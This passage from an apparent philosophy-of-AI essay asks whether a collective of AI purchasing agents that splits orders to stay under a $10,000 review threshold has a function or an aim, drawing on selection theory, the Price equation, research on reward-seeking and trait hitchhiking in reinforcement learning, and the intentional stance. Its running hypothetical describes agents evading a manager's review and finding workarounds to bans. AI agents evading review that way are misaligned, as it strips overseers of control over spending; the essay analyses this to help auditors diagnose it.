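The agents must also discover the new rule only through its results. If the firm announced the rule, an agent might stop splitting orders because of the effects it expected, and the experiment would no longer show that actual effects matter.

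A result in which splitting spreads in all the copies is harder to interpret. Escaping review may be a by-product, or it may be one of two effects that can each keep the splitting going. Wright notes that a ritual that serves two functions is less vulnerable to decay than a ritual that serves one. If suppliers ship small orders faster, agents might keep splitting orders for that reason alone, even though escaping review would also have been enough on its own. To tell which is the case, the firm would have to remove each advantage separately and then both together.

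Not knowing the parts of the loop also makes it harder to predict what will happen when conditions change. Suppose the manager starts to approve orders within an hour instead of a few days. If the firm knows that its agents copy whichever orders the search tool lists first, and that the tool sorts orders by delivery time to the minute, it can expect even an hour's delay to favour splitting. If it knows only that there is a loop, it has to run the copies again with the shorter delay to find out. It also has fewer remedies. It could stop split orders from escaping review, since it has tested that, but it would have no particular reason to try changing how the search tool sorts its results.

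Further reruns can reveal part of the mechanism. If splitting stops spreading when the firm hides the shared record from the agents, the loop probably passes through the record, though the firm may still not know what each agent does with the entries. Knowledge of how a loop works therefore comes in degrees, and the firm may need only enough to choose a remedy.

In one respect the firm is little better off than the anthropologist. It can copy its agents, but not the manager, the suppliers or the department heads, so it has to replace them with recordings or simulations. If department heads keep the splitting going by sending more work to the fastest agents, a rerun without them could miss that loop. The problem is worse when the agents belong to competing firms and affect one another through a market, because no single firm could copy them all. An auditor might then have to compare markets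 with different rules, as Kincaid would compare societies, and Elster's worry about common causes would apply in full.

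## Selection, reinforcement and copying as mechanisms

Reruns could convince the firm that its agents keep splitting orders because doing so avoids review, yet leave it unsure how that effect sustains the habit. In the most likely explanations, the agents' habits differ, and some last or multiply at the expense of others because of their effects. Philosophers of biology have studied this kind of history closely because it lets them discuss what a heart or a claw is for without assuming that anyone designed it.

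### Selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound, and we call the pumping its function but not the sound. On one account described in Justin Garson's *Function and Teleology*, this is because animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had young with similar hearts, while the sound made no difference. Pumping is therefore the heart's "selected effect". A child has a heart because her ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because hers will, so the explanation doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one.

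Natural selection works through reproduction, but many habits don't reproduce. Garson's later work therefore covers differential retention, in which some variants last while others disappear, as well as differential reproduction, in which some variants leave more copies. Araújo and Ochoa adopt this extension and give learning from feedback as an example. A baby learns to cry for its parents by trying many noises and keeping the ones that bring somebody. Similarly, an AI agent that adjusts its habits to its own results could keep splitting orders because of the effects of splitting them, even if no other agent ever copied it.

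Once retention can give something a function, it is harder to limit which effects count as functions. Garson mentions a person whose heart sounds alert a doctor to a dangerous condition in time to treat it. The sounds help to explain why the person is still alive, and so why the heart is still there, but it would be odd to conclude that this heart now has the function of making sounds. Requiring the retention to be "differential" seems to help, because there was no group of hearts in which noisy ones lasted at the expense of quiet ones. An auditor should likewise ask what other behavior order splitting displaced. If an agent has split orders since its first day and never tried anything else, the fact that it still does so is weak evidence that it continues because of any effect of splitting.

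Other philosophers use "function" to mean what a thing contributes to a larger system, as when a knife tightens a screw. These role functions depend on which system is being considered. As Araújo and Ochoa point out, even the heart's thumping has a role function in medical monitoring. Order-splitting could have a role function on the day it first happens, by getting some laptops delivered. It has a selected effect only later, if agents copy or keep it because of something it did.

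Selected effects can also change. The YMCA at first focused narrowly on winning religious converts. As it opened its membership to people of all ages and religions, its purpose shifted towards exercise and social activities. The purchasing agents might at first copy split orders because suppliers ship small orders faster. After the suppliers improve their stock, the agents might keep copying split orders because these go through without waiting for a manager. If the firm later abolished approvals, splitting might survive for a while out of habit, much as the human appendix has survived. An auditor therefore needs to know the habit's recent history as well as its origin.

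### Where a loop could run among AI agents

Ylikoski traced the idea of the feedback loop to Stinchcombe, who described how a behaviour can last because other people like it and reward it with status, favours or access to resources. Araújo and Ochoa discuss several other social processes that can select among practices. Organisations compete for legitimacy as well as customers, so a charity may keep a useless procedure because grant-makers expect to see it. Conquerors impose their own institutions. Breeders gave bulldogs squashed faces because people liked them, though the faces don't help the dogs survive.

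Deliberate design is harder to classify. Some philosophers see it as selection among options in the designer's mind. Araújo and Ochoa treat it mainly as a source of variation, because a designer's intention may explain why a thing first appeared without explaining why people went on making it. The air-filled bicycle tyre, for example, began as a way to reduce vibration, but its producers later won over other cyclists by presenting it as a way to go faster. The distinction is useful for AI agents because they can invent things on purpose. One purchasing agent might split an order to get around the manager, while the rest copy its format only because the laptops came early. The first agent's intention would then explain the invention, but its spread would have a functional explanation.

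Four processes could close a loop in an AI collective:

| Process | What varies | What lasts or multiplies | What decides which variants do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by reinforcement | A model's responses to a task | The tendencies behind high-scoring responses | The grader's score |
| Operators choosing configurations | Agents' instructions, tools and settings | The settings of agents that perform well | Results on the measure the operator checks |
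| Imitation among agents | Formats and methods in the shared record | The formats that other agents reuse | Whatever makes an entry look successful or easy to find |
| Competition among deployers | The AI systems that rival firms use | The systems of firms that stay in business | Profit, which depends partly on what the systems do |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is mostly retention, although the developer may then install the trained model in all 200 agents at once. Suppose the grader scores each purchase by its delivery date. A model that sometimes splits orders will get a higher score by escaping review only if the simulated firm has a manager who takes days to approve orders. If the developer left approvals out of the simulation, escaping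 them cannot have affected the scores, and an auditor can rule out this loop by reading the simulation's code.

An operator can spread splitting without knowing that it exists. For example, she might compare the agents' average delivery times every month and give the settings of the ten fastest to the other agents. She then copies everything in those settings, including parts that had nothing to do with speed. When agents imitate one another, they may instead copy only the format of another agent's order, not its settings.

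Competition could preserve a habit that nobody inside a company favours. Companies whose agents split orders might serve customers sooner and take business from competitors, at least until one of them loses a lot of money on unchecked purchases. This would probably be the slowest of the four processes and the hardest to detect from inside one company.

The processes can also work against each other. An operator who checks total spending may keep removing the agents that split orders while the remaining agents keep relearning the practice from the record. Splitting might then persist at a steady level, which the operator's choices alone would not explain.

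### Calculating the spread

Suppose that 20 of the 200 purchasing agents, or 10%, split their large orders. At the end of each week, every agent picks an agent from the record and adopts its format for the following week. They are 1.2 times as likely to pick a given splitter as a given agent that places whole orders. How fast will splitting spread?

George Price published an equation in 1970 that answers questions like this. He wanted to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes, but the equation applies to anything that leaves copies:

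Δp = Cov(w, s) / w̄ + E(w × Δs) / w̄

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is 1 for an agent that splits orders and 0 for an agent that does not.
- p is the average of s over all the agents, which is the splitters' share. Δp is the change in that share from one week to the next.
- w is the number of agents that adopt a given agent's format, and w̄ is the average of w.
- Cov(w, s) is the covariance of w and s: the average of w × s, minus the average of w times the average of s. It is positive if splitters get more copies than other agents do.
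- Δs is the difference between the copies and the original. It is 0 if agents copy faithfully.
- E means the average over all the agents.

Only the ratio between the copying rates matters for the expected result, so w can be 1.2 for splitters and 1 for everyone else. With faithful copying, the last term is zero. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The average of w is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02.
2. The average of w × s is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, because s is 0 for everyone else.
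3. The covariance is 0.12 − 1.02 × 0.1 = 0.018.
4. The change in the share is 0.018 / 1.02, or about 0.018.

The expected share therefore rises from 10% to 11.8% in the first week. The ratio of splitters to other agents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each week. This modest advantage is enough to take splitters past half the population in week 13 and above 90% by week 25.

If the agents copy splitters and non-splitters at equal rates, w is 1 for every agent. The average of w × s and the product of the averages of w and s are then both 0.1, so the covariance is zero. The expected share of splitters stays at 10%, however much harm splitting does and however much anyone gains from it.

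The last term of the equation matters when copying is unreliable. If 15% of the agents that pick a splitter to copy place whole orders anyway, their errors exactly cancel the advantage and the splitters' share stays at 10%. Copying errors can also favor splitting. If an update capped the order form at $9,999, agents copying whole orders would split them instead, so splitting would spread without any difference in copying rates. The effects of splitting would not explain its spread, though a graph of the splitters' share might look much the same.

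Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning in language models. Their population is all possible prompt-response pairs. They replace w / w̄ with the factor by which a training step changes a pair's probability, and s can be any measurable trait of the pair. They tested the equation by tracking 15 internal features of a small model while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. The estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

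Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast a training run. The same limit applies to the purchasing agents. The prediction for round 13 depends on the extra assumption that the 1.2 stays constant, and it might well change. For instance, as splitting became common, suppliers could run short of small lots, and the advantage would shrink.

### What agents copy and what comes with it

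In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober describes a child's toy containing balls of several sizes. When the child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, fall through the holes to the bottom. Sober says there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because size determined which balls fell through. Small red balls would have fallen through too.

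If splitters are faster, and so get copied more, only because suppliers ship small orders sooner, then escaping review is a by-product, like the colour green. If split orders instead arrived early because they skipped the manager's queue, escaping review would help cause the copying and would be selected for, though only as a means to speed. In that case, a manager who still reviewed every order but approved each within a minute would remove nearly all of the splitters' advantage.

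The Price equation cannot separate these cases. If splitters are copied more often, the covariance is positive for splitting, fast delivery and escaping review, just as it would be for both the colour and the size of the balls. To separate them, someone has to change one property while leaving the other alone, as the firm did when it reran its agents with the pieces of each order held for approval.

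Selecting for one trait can change others. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues think something similar happens when developers train language models. They call a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common although the reward does not explicitly target it. In a simulation, they gave each possible action a hidden quality and rewarded the model for quality alone. A trait that did nothing to earn reward spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

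Their experiment with a real language model is more complicated. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions and included a suggested answer with each one. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, the suggestions had almost no influence by the end.

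Soubki and colleagues present this as hitchhiking, and it fits their definition. But the example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right half the time is much better than a guess. A model that was bad at arithmetic would have earned more reward by following suggestions. In Sober's terms, there was probably selection for following suggestions, and the habit of following *wrong* ones came with it. An auditor therefore can't dismiss escape from review as a by-product just because no grader rewarded it, since it may have been a good way to get something that the grader did reward.

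Their comparison with the long-tailed widowbird has a similar problem. They say a male's long tail is correlated with fitness but doesn't cause it. But in the experiment they cite, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males mated more successfully. That looks like selection for long tails, because the females responded to the tails themselves.

### Why traits spread in reinforcement learning

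A habit's prospects in training depend on how common it is at the start as well as how well it scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines the two in a formula for a training method that compares several attempts at the same task:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is their average advantage, meaning their score relative to the other attempts. κη is a constant that reflects how fast the model learns. Δθ is the resulting increase in the model's tendency towards the behaviour, on a logarithmic scale. The report compares predictions with results across 318 training runs. The developers found that they could predict changes in behaviour more accurately by using both starting prevalence and advantage.

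The formula implies that rare habits spread slowly at first in training. With the same relative score, a habit that appears in 1% of attempts is reinforced a tenth as strongly as one that appears in 10%. Among the purchasing agents, by contrast, the ratio of splitters to others grew by the same factor each week, however few splitters there were. The weekly calculation could therefore be a poor guide to how long a rare habit would take to become common in training.

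*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Discussion of these pressures has so far been mostly qualitative, so the paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring them. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

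A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests why. *Physics of RL* loosely defines a reward-seeker as an AI model that habitually thinks about how to get reward, across many tasks, and acts accordingly. Practice on one task strengthens this habit a little on the others, while a skill that suits only one task gains less from the rest of the training. With enough different tasks, the general habit can become dominant even if it was rare at the start, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the narrow skills do. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that the mathematical model makes unrealistic assumptions, such as that an AI model that gets better at a task without thinking about reward gets no better at it when it does think about reward.

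The prediction matters for the purchasing agents because their developer might train them on simulations of many firms. Splitting orders to keep each one below $10,000 would help at a firm with that threshold, but not at one where a committee approves all furniture. Finding whatever holds up an order and getting around it would help at both. Varied training might therefore favour the general strategy, and a model that had learned it would be much closer to a goal-holder than one that had learned only to write $9,000 orders.

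The evidence on whether training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right, since the models and their training differ, so an auditor would need evidence about the particular model the firm uses.

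### Chance drift

Habits can also spread by luck, which biologists call drift. Araújo and Ochoa treat drift as the alternative to selection, and quote Jack Goldstone's description of histories in which "it just happened that this happened first, then this, then that". A habit that spread this way has no selected effect, even if it turns out to be useful.

Suppose again that the agents pick whom to copy every week, but have no preference for splitters or anyone else. The expected number of splitters stays at 20, but the actual number will typically move up or down by about four in the first week. The 1.2 advantage would have added only three or four. We can therefore learn almost nothing from one week of data about whether there is selection. The covariance in Price's equation doesn't help, because it will be positive whenever splitters happen to get more copies.

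Luck and the advantage become easier to tell apart over a longer period. After 13 weeks, luck alone would typically have moved the number of splitters by about 15. A rise from 20 to more than 100 would be extremely unlikely by luck alone, but we should expect it with the advantage. A habit with an advantage can still die out by chance while it is rare. If splitting had started with a single agent, this would have happened about two times in three with the same 1.2 advantage.

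Drift is much stronger if many agents copy the same source. Suppose an operator picks one of the 200 agents at random and installs its settings in all the others. She has a 10% chance of picking a splitter, in which case all the agents split orders the next morning. Something similar can happen if she picks the fastest agent, which may be fast because it has a better list of suppliers and just happen to split orders as well. A sudden change in 200 agents may look like strong evidence of selection when it results from only one choice.

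An auditor also has to consider how the case came to her attention. If a hundred firms like this one each started with 10% of their agents splitting orders, and the agents copied one another without any preference, splitting would eventually take over in about ten firms and vanish from the rest, provided no new habits appeared. Only those ten would call an auditor. At each of them she would find that nearly every agent splits its orders and hardly any order reaches a manager, although escaping review did nothing to spread the habit.

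## The difference between a function and an aim

Suppose the auditor has ruled out luck, and the firm's reruns and shared record show that agents copy split orders because these orders skip the manager's queue and arrive early. This meets Elster's requirement of a feedback loop, so escaping review is a function of splitting. But it does not establish the manager's suspicion that the agents were *trying* to escape review, because something can have a function without trying to do anything, as a heart does when it pumps blood.

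### Two kinds of purpose

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, distinguishes two kinds of purpose in human behaviour. A function is an external purpose, an effect that helps to keep a behaviour going. A goal is internal, and guides behaviour when somebody represents a state of the world, compares it with how things are and acts to make the two match.

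Most people eat because they are hungry or enjoy the food. Few eat to supply their bodies with protein, and for most of history nobody knew that food did this, but supplying protein is still one function of eating. Goals and functions can conflict. Couples who use contraception pursue sex as a goal while blocking its reproductive function, and a defence lawyer may privately hope that the court convicts his client.

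It is harder to see how functions could act on people who plan. If a planner notices a good result and repeats the action to get it again, the result has simply become an intention. One reply is that functions work only through habits and reflexes. Castelfranchi (1998), in *Through the Minds of the Agents*, rejects this reply and argues that deliberate actions have functions too. His account has five steps:

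1. An agent acts on its beliefs and goals.
2. The action has an effect that the agent does not intend.
3. The effect strengthens the beliefs or goals that led to the action.
4. In similar circumstances, the agent is therefore more likely to do the same thing, which produces the effect again.
5. The behaviour now exists partly because of the effect, although the agent still does not intend it.

Suppose a purchasing agent wants laptops by Friday and believes that small orders are reliable. It splits its order, no manager holds up the pieces, and the laptops come on Wednesday. Escaping review has strengthened the agent's belief that small orders are reliable, so it will probably split the next order too, even though that belief is not about review. In Castelfranchi's words, social functions maintain themselves "through agents' mental representations but not as mental representations". An auditor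 could find a sensible plan in every agent's notes and still miss the function, because no plan would mention escaping review.

The idea applies to software agents as well as people. Castelfranchi's *The theory of social functions* (2001) presents it as a challenge for research on multi-agent learning, in which several software agents learn while they affect one another. The effect does not have to be good for the agents. In one of Castelfranchi's examples, passers-by who see litter in a street may conclude that nobody minds it and drop more, although none of them wants a dirty street.

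### Goals and pseudo-goals

A thermostat set to 20°C has a goal in Castelfranchi's sense, since storing a number can be enough to represent a goal. According to Araújo and Ochoa, such a system needs a built-in goal, a monitor that compares a signal from the surroundings with that goal, and an effector that acts on the difference. If someone opens a window, the thermostat detects the drop in temperature and the boiler runs longer.

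The engineers also designed the heating to burn as little fuel as possible. Nothing in the system measures fuel use or compares it with a target, so if the burner became dirty and used a third more fuel, the system would hold the room at 20°C and do nothing about the waste. Somebody who watched it for a winter might still conclude that it aims to save fuel. Castelfranchi calls saving fuel a pseudo-goal, a way the designers made the system work that looks from outside like something the system pursues. He thinks people have pseudo-goals too. We tend to reject claims that contradict what we already believe, but rarely with the intention of keeping our beliefs consistent.

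Escaping review could be something the purchasing agents steer by, like the temperature, or only a side effect, like the fuel. If they steer only by delivery dates, they will not react when more orders start to reach the manager, as long as the laptops still arrive on time.

An agent's notes can mislead an auditor about whether it has an aim. *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (Castelfranchi, 2022) describes habits that include an expectation without a goal. A driver sees a red light, brakes, and expects the car to slow down. When it does, the habit gets stronger. The red light starts this process, whereas a driver acting on a goal would start from the goal, compare it with the world and then look for something to do. An agent that writes "this will go straight through" may be recording a habitual expectation. If so, success makes the agent more likely to split again, but it would not look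 for another way past the manager if splitting failed.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) draws a similar distinction between AI systems. AlexNet, an early image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it labelled a picture, received the correct label and adjusted itself to come closer next time. It has the function of classifying images, but Butlin argues that it has no goal, because its answers don't affect which picture comes next and it never learned to use one answer to set up another.

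Reinforcement learning is different because a system's actions affect what it meets later. In a common method, the system keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will eventually follow from each action. After acting, it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward, Q(next) is the estimated value of the best action now available, and Q(now) is the old estimate for the action just taken. γ is a discount on later rewards, here 0.9. Suppose that opening an account with a supplier takes a purchasing agent a day, which counts as a reward of −1, but lets it place a fast order that it values at 10. If it has so far valued opening an account at 0, the error is R + γQ(next) − Q(now) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8, and its estimate goes up. It will come to open accounts because they make fast orders possible. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour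 and takes it as grounds for saying that the system has goals.

The model inside each purchasing agent may well have goals by this standard, but it isn't obvious that copying from the shared record gives the group any. The agents judge each order separately, by how quickly it arrived, and nothing credits an earlier step that made a fast order possible. This process can give splitting a function, but it probably couldn't teach the group to send the manager a few large orders first to win his trust.

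### Correcting errors and finding other routes

Persistence (returning to course after a disturbance) and plasticity (reaching the same end by different routes) let an auditor look for an aim without first finding where the system stores it. Both come in degrees. The thermostat brings the room back to 20°C after someone opens a window, and it can start from 5°C or 15°C, but if the boiler fails it will not switch on an electric heater. A marble in a bowl does even less. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, but stops if someone glues a pencil across its path.

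A market is a more instructive case. Araújo and Ochoa take from Marx the idea that competition forces a business owner to pursue profit whatever he personally wants. A baker who hates working at night has to do it if his rivals do. If the town then bans night baking, the bakeries that survive will be those that find another way to have fresh bread by seven, perhaps by freezing the dough. The pursuit of profit is therefore persistent and plastic. Araújo and Ochoa nevertheless deny that capitalism has an aim of its own. On their view, the bakers' behaviour is directed at profit, and capitalism is the environment that rewards some choices and punishes others.

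An ant colony has a better claim to having an aim than the purchasing agents do. If a branch falls across a trail, the foragers find a way around it, and when one food source runs out, the colony moves on to another. Colonies also reproduce, and over many generations those that recovered from such setbacks left more daughter colonies, so selection has favored recovering as a group. The purchasing agents have no comparable history. Their copying has selected among order formats, and making one format common does not by itself equip the group to replace it.

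Suppose the agents respond to a lower threshold by placing smaller orders, and to a ban on splitting orders by switching to monthly subscriptions. This behavior looks both persistent and plastic, but the switch to subscriptions could have happened in two ways. A few agents may have always used subscriptions, and these were the quickest orders left to copy once splitting was banned. Or the ban may have made the agents search for an alternative.

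*Upper-directed systems* (McShea 2012) might not separate these cases, since it places evolution alongside thermostats and torpedoes as a seemingly goal-directed system. Castelfranchi's account gives a reason to separate them: in goal-driven action, a mismatch between the goal and the world triggers the search. Plain selection works only on the variants that happen to arise, and a ban does not make new ones arise faster. McShea and Babcock argue against sharp dichotomies such as the one between systems that can intend and systems that cannot. They may be right that there is no clean boundary, because a group could search a little harder after each setback. The difference would still affect how soon the firm should expect a workaround, and whether it should expect one that no agent had tried before.

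Agents that search for a way around a rule may not be trying to escape review. All 200 agents want their laptops quickly, so a rule that delays laptops gives each of them a reason to try something else. The group can then look determined to avoid the manager when its members are only in a hurry. The group aims at escaping review only if something in it responds to review itself, rather than to the delay.

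That could happen without any agent having this aim. Suppose some agents keep a list of orders that the manager is holding, so that departments know what to expect. Other agents tidy the record, and their tidying rule deletes any order template that appears on the list. Others write a new template whenever they cannot find one. Each job is harmless on its own, but together they work like a thermostat. The list is the monitor, the deleting and rewriting are the effector, and the target, an empty list, exists only in the tidying rule. If the manager began approving every order within a minute, agents that cared only about speed would no longer have a reason to avoid him, but this group would keep replacing templates until hardly any orders reached him.

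### Who benefits and whose aim it is

People who suspect a hidden purpose often ask who benefits. In the case of the purchasing agents, there are at least three possible answers. The agents finish their tasks sooner. The group as a whole may survive longer, because a firm that sees quick deliveries will renew its contract. The company that supplies the software may also make more money. If it charges $5 per order, a request for laptops that used to bring in $5 now brings in $20, because it produces four orders instead of one.

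In *Feedback Mechanisms and Their Beneficiaries* (2000), the philosopher Peter McLaughlin argues that a trait can have a function only if it belongs with some system that can be better or worse off, such as an organism. In *Self-Reproducing Systems* (2000), he complains that most recent writers on biology have dropped this condition, and that the study of social functions has largely disappeared along with it. The usual objection to the condition is that a benefit may have nothing to do with why the trait is there. McLaughlin answers that a part can help maintain the system that keeps rebuilding the part.

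The purchasing agents probably do not form a system of this kind. They do not repair or replace themselves, and they would stop running if the firm stopped paying for them. On McLaughlin's view, splitting might therefore have no function *for the group*, though it could still have one for the supplier. His requirement that a function have a beneficiary helps prevent careless claims about what is good for a collective.

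In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose testing whether something could survive and reproduce if it were moved to a random place in its normal environment. Bee colonies survive when beekeepers move their hives, so a colony is at least a candidate for having goals. A kidney needs a surgeon to reconnect it, so it is a poor candidate and more likely part of something that has goals. The purchasing agents resemble the kidney, because in another firm they would do nothing until somebody gave them passwords, suppliers and an order form. Agents that could rent their own computers and copy themselves there would be closer to the hive. Bourrat and Barron restrict the test to living things and to the goals of survival and reproduction, so failing it would not show that the purchasing agents have no aim of escaping review.

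Survival is also an ambiguous aim. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* notes that theorists who identify an organism's goal with its own existence sometimes mean existence in general and sometimes the particular conditions that the organism maintains. Suppose the firm offers to keep all the agents running but to review every order. The group would have a reason to resist if it aimed to preserve its present way of working, but not if it aimed only to keep running.

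The aim belongs to whatever contains the target, the monitor and the effector, and none of the three benefits is enough to identify that. The software supplier may earn four times as much without having noticed, in which case its profit is a by-product. If it did notice, and chose the agents' settings to bring in more fees, the aim is the supplier's. If a single agent contains the target, monitor and effector, the aim is that agent's, even if 199 others carry it out. It makes sense to attribute the aim to the group only when these parts are spread over several agents, as with the list of held orders.

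### Four explanations of a harmful pattern

Order-splitting that leaves large sums unchecked could therefore have any of these explanations:

| Explanation | What has to be true | How it could look at the firm | Is there a misaligned aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by-product | The pattern does harm, but the harmful effect plays no part in keeping it going | Agents copy split orders because suppliers ship small orders sooner | No |
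| Harmful function | The harmful effect keeps the pattern going through a feedback loop, but nothing steers towards that effect | Agents copy split orders because these skip the manager's queue | No |
| Distributed aim | The group detects departures from an end and corrects them, and no member holds that end | Listing, deleting and rewriting templates together keep orders away from the manager | Yes, the group's |
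| Hidden goal-holder | An agent or a person represents the end and acts to bring it about | One agent writes the template that the others use, in order to avoid the manager | Yes, the goal-holder's |

The last two answers assume that the firm does want the manager to review large orders.

Both explanations can apply at once. An agent with a goal may invent a format that other agents then copy because it is fast. The format then has a function for most of the group and serves an aim for one member. Removing that member would not stop the splitting, but it would remove the agent most likely to invent something new when the firm changes its rules.

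The phrase "collective aim" fits poorly when one agent holds a goal and hides it from the rest. If 199 agents in a firm unknowingly carry out the plan of one misaligned agent, the aim belongs to that agent. If the others understood the plan and adjusted their own work to make it succeed, the group would share an aim, much as a team of burglars does, and nobody would need a theory of functions to explain it.

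### Whether a harmful function is misalignment

There is a good case for calling a harmful function misalignment even though nothing aims at the harm. People want aligned AI systems so that the systems will do what they intend, and a harmful function defeats their intentions more systematically than a by-product does. If agents split orders only because suppliers ship small ones sooner, the splitting depends on the suppliers' stock, and the loss of review is bad luck. But if agents copy split orders because these escape review, the loss of review makes splitting spread, and the firm has set up a copying process that favours what it wanted to prevent. Splitting will then spread fastest where the manager is slowest, and any new gap in his checks will favour whatever format gets through it.

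A harmful function can also come to resemble an aim. If the agents keep trying new formats and copying the quick ones, the group may eventually get round a ban that nobody set out to evade. If the developer then trains its next model on whole sequences of purchases, scoring each sequence by its delivery date, the model could learn to take steps now that get it past a manager later. On Butlin's account, a system acquires goals by learning in this way. If a firm waits for proof of an aim before it worries, the problem might get worse in the meantime.

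This would make every bad incentive a case of misalignment, but that seems acceptable. If a firm pays its purchasing staff for each order they place, people will readily say that the pay scheme is misaligned with the firm's interests, and nobody takes them to mean that the scheme wants anything.

A harmful function is not enough to show that a group has an aim, because a group with an aim would look for workarounds. A firm that wrongly expected workarounds might shut down 200 useful agents when it only needed to add up the pieces of each order. If it wrongly ruled workarounds out, it would add up the pieces, assume the problem was solved, and find out about the subscriptions some months later.

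## Attributing aims by prediction instead of mechanism

The firm mainly wants to know what the purchasing agents will do next. It could treat the 200 agents as a single agent that wants to keep orders away from the manager, and check whether the group does what such an agent would do when he lowers his threshold or goes on holiday. It would not need to trace how splitting spread. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a group has an aim if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. On their view, the auditor could establish an aim without first finding a feedback loop, or even a target, a monitor and an effector.

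### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance has four steps:

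1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, in the light of what it believes.

In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, learns that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian physicist might make the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle involved. Dennett thinks a Martian who did only that would miss a real pattern, because the caller could have taken another road or gone to another shop and still arrived with wine. He holds that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is "perfectly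 objective".

An auditor who reads the purchasing log line by line could miss a similar pattern, because four small orders, a monthly subscription and a purchase on another department's budget look unrelated. The auditor can connect them by supposing that the group wants to avoid the manager, and can then predict that the group's next new purchasing method will also avoid him.

Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams and thermostats as well as people. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, and that one can trick it with a more obvious path. Dennett accepts that the stance works at least a little even here. If so, the firm would learn almost nothing from finding that it works a little for the purchasing agents. The auditor would need to know how much better the stance predicts the agents' behavior than the simpler assumption that they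 copy whatever arrived early.

### Pettit's tests for a group

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit apply a related idea to groups in *Group Agency* (2011). One of their examples is a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. In Pettit's restatement, the bottles vary in size, shape, distance and direction, so the robot has to register each situation and adjust to it. A machine that could lift only one bottle from one spot would be much less convincing as an agent.

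On List and Pettit's account, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share beliefs or desires. Suppose three purchasing agents will use a supplier only if it is both cheap and reliable. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is cheap but unreliable, and the third thinks it is reliable but expensive. If they vote on each point separately, each passes two to one, so the group buys, although two of the three members would not. The judgement then seems to be the group's own. But the second agent might foresee this and vote that the supplier is expensive to stop the purchase. To predict what such a group will do, one may have to consider its members' own beliefs and desires.

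Pettit (2014), in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, distinguishes between evidence from how a system deals with its impersonal environment and evidence from how it deals with people. He thinks that in practice only dealings with people can establish that a group is an agent. The group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments.

The purchasing agents would probably fail this test. If the firm offered to approve every order within an hour in return for an end to splitting, a trade union in their position could accept and hold its members to the deal, but the 200 agents have no way to accept as a group. This is a good reason not to hold the group responsible as we might hold a company responsible, but not a good reason to deny that it has an aim. The agents that list held orders, delete their templates and write new ones could keep orders away from the manager for years, even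 if the group can't make an agreement with him.

### A simple model that survives intervention

Jørgensen and colleagues make the predictive approach mathematically exact. They begin with a causal game, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each point in the diagram is a decision, a chance event or a utility, which is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. In a game about one purchasing agent, arrows would run from the order's format and the manager's speed to the delivery date.

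The diagram also includes policies. A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does given what it observes, such as "split any request of $10,000 or more". The policy may depend on circumstances, including other agents' policies.

They define an agent as anything whose policy is rational for some utility function in every circumstance the model covers. By "rational" they mostly mean that no other policy would give a higher expected utility with everything else held fixed, which game theorists call a best response. The agent is non-trivial if there are at least two circumstances in which it would act differently on the same observations. For example, if the firm lowers its threshold from $10,000 to $5,000, an agent that switches from $9,000 orders to $4,500 orders for the same laptops has responded to the change.

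To find out whether a group is an agent, they compare a detailed model of its members with a simpler model in which one agent replaces several. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if the following holds for every intervention y in an agreed range:

distribution of τ(V) after y = distribution of V* after ω(y)

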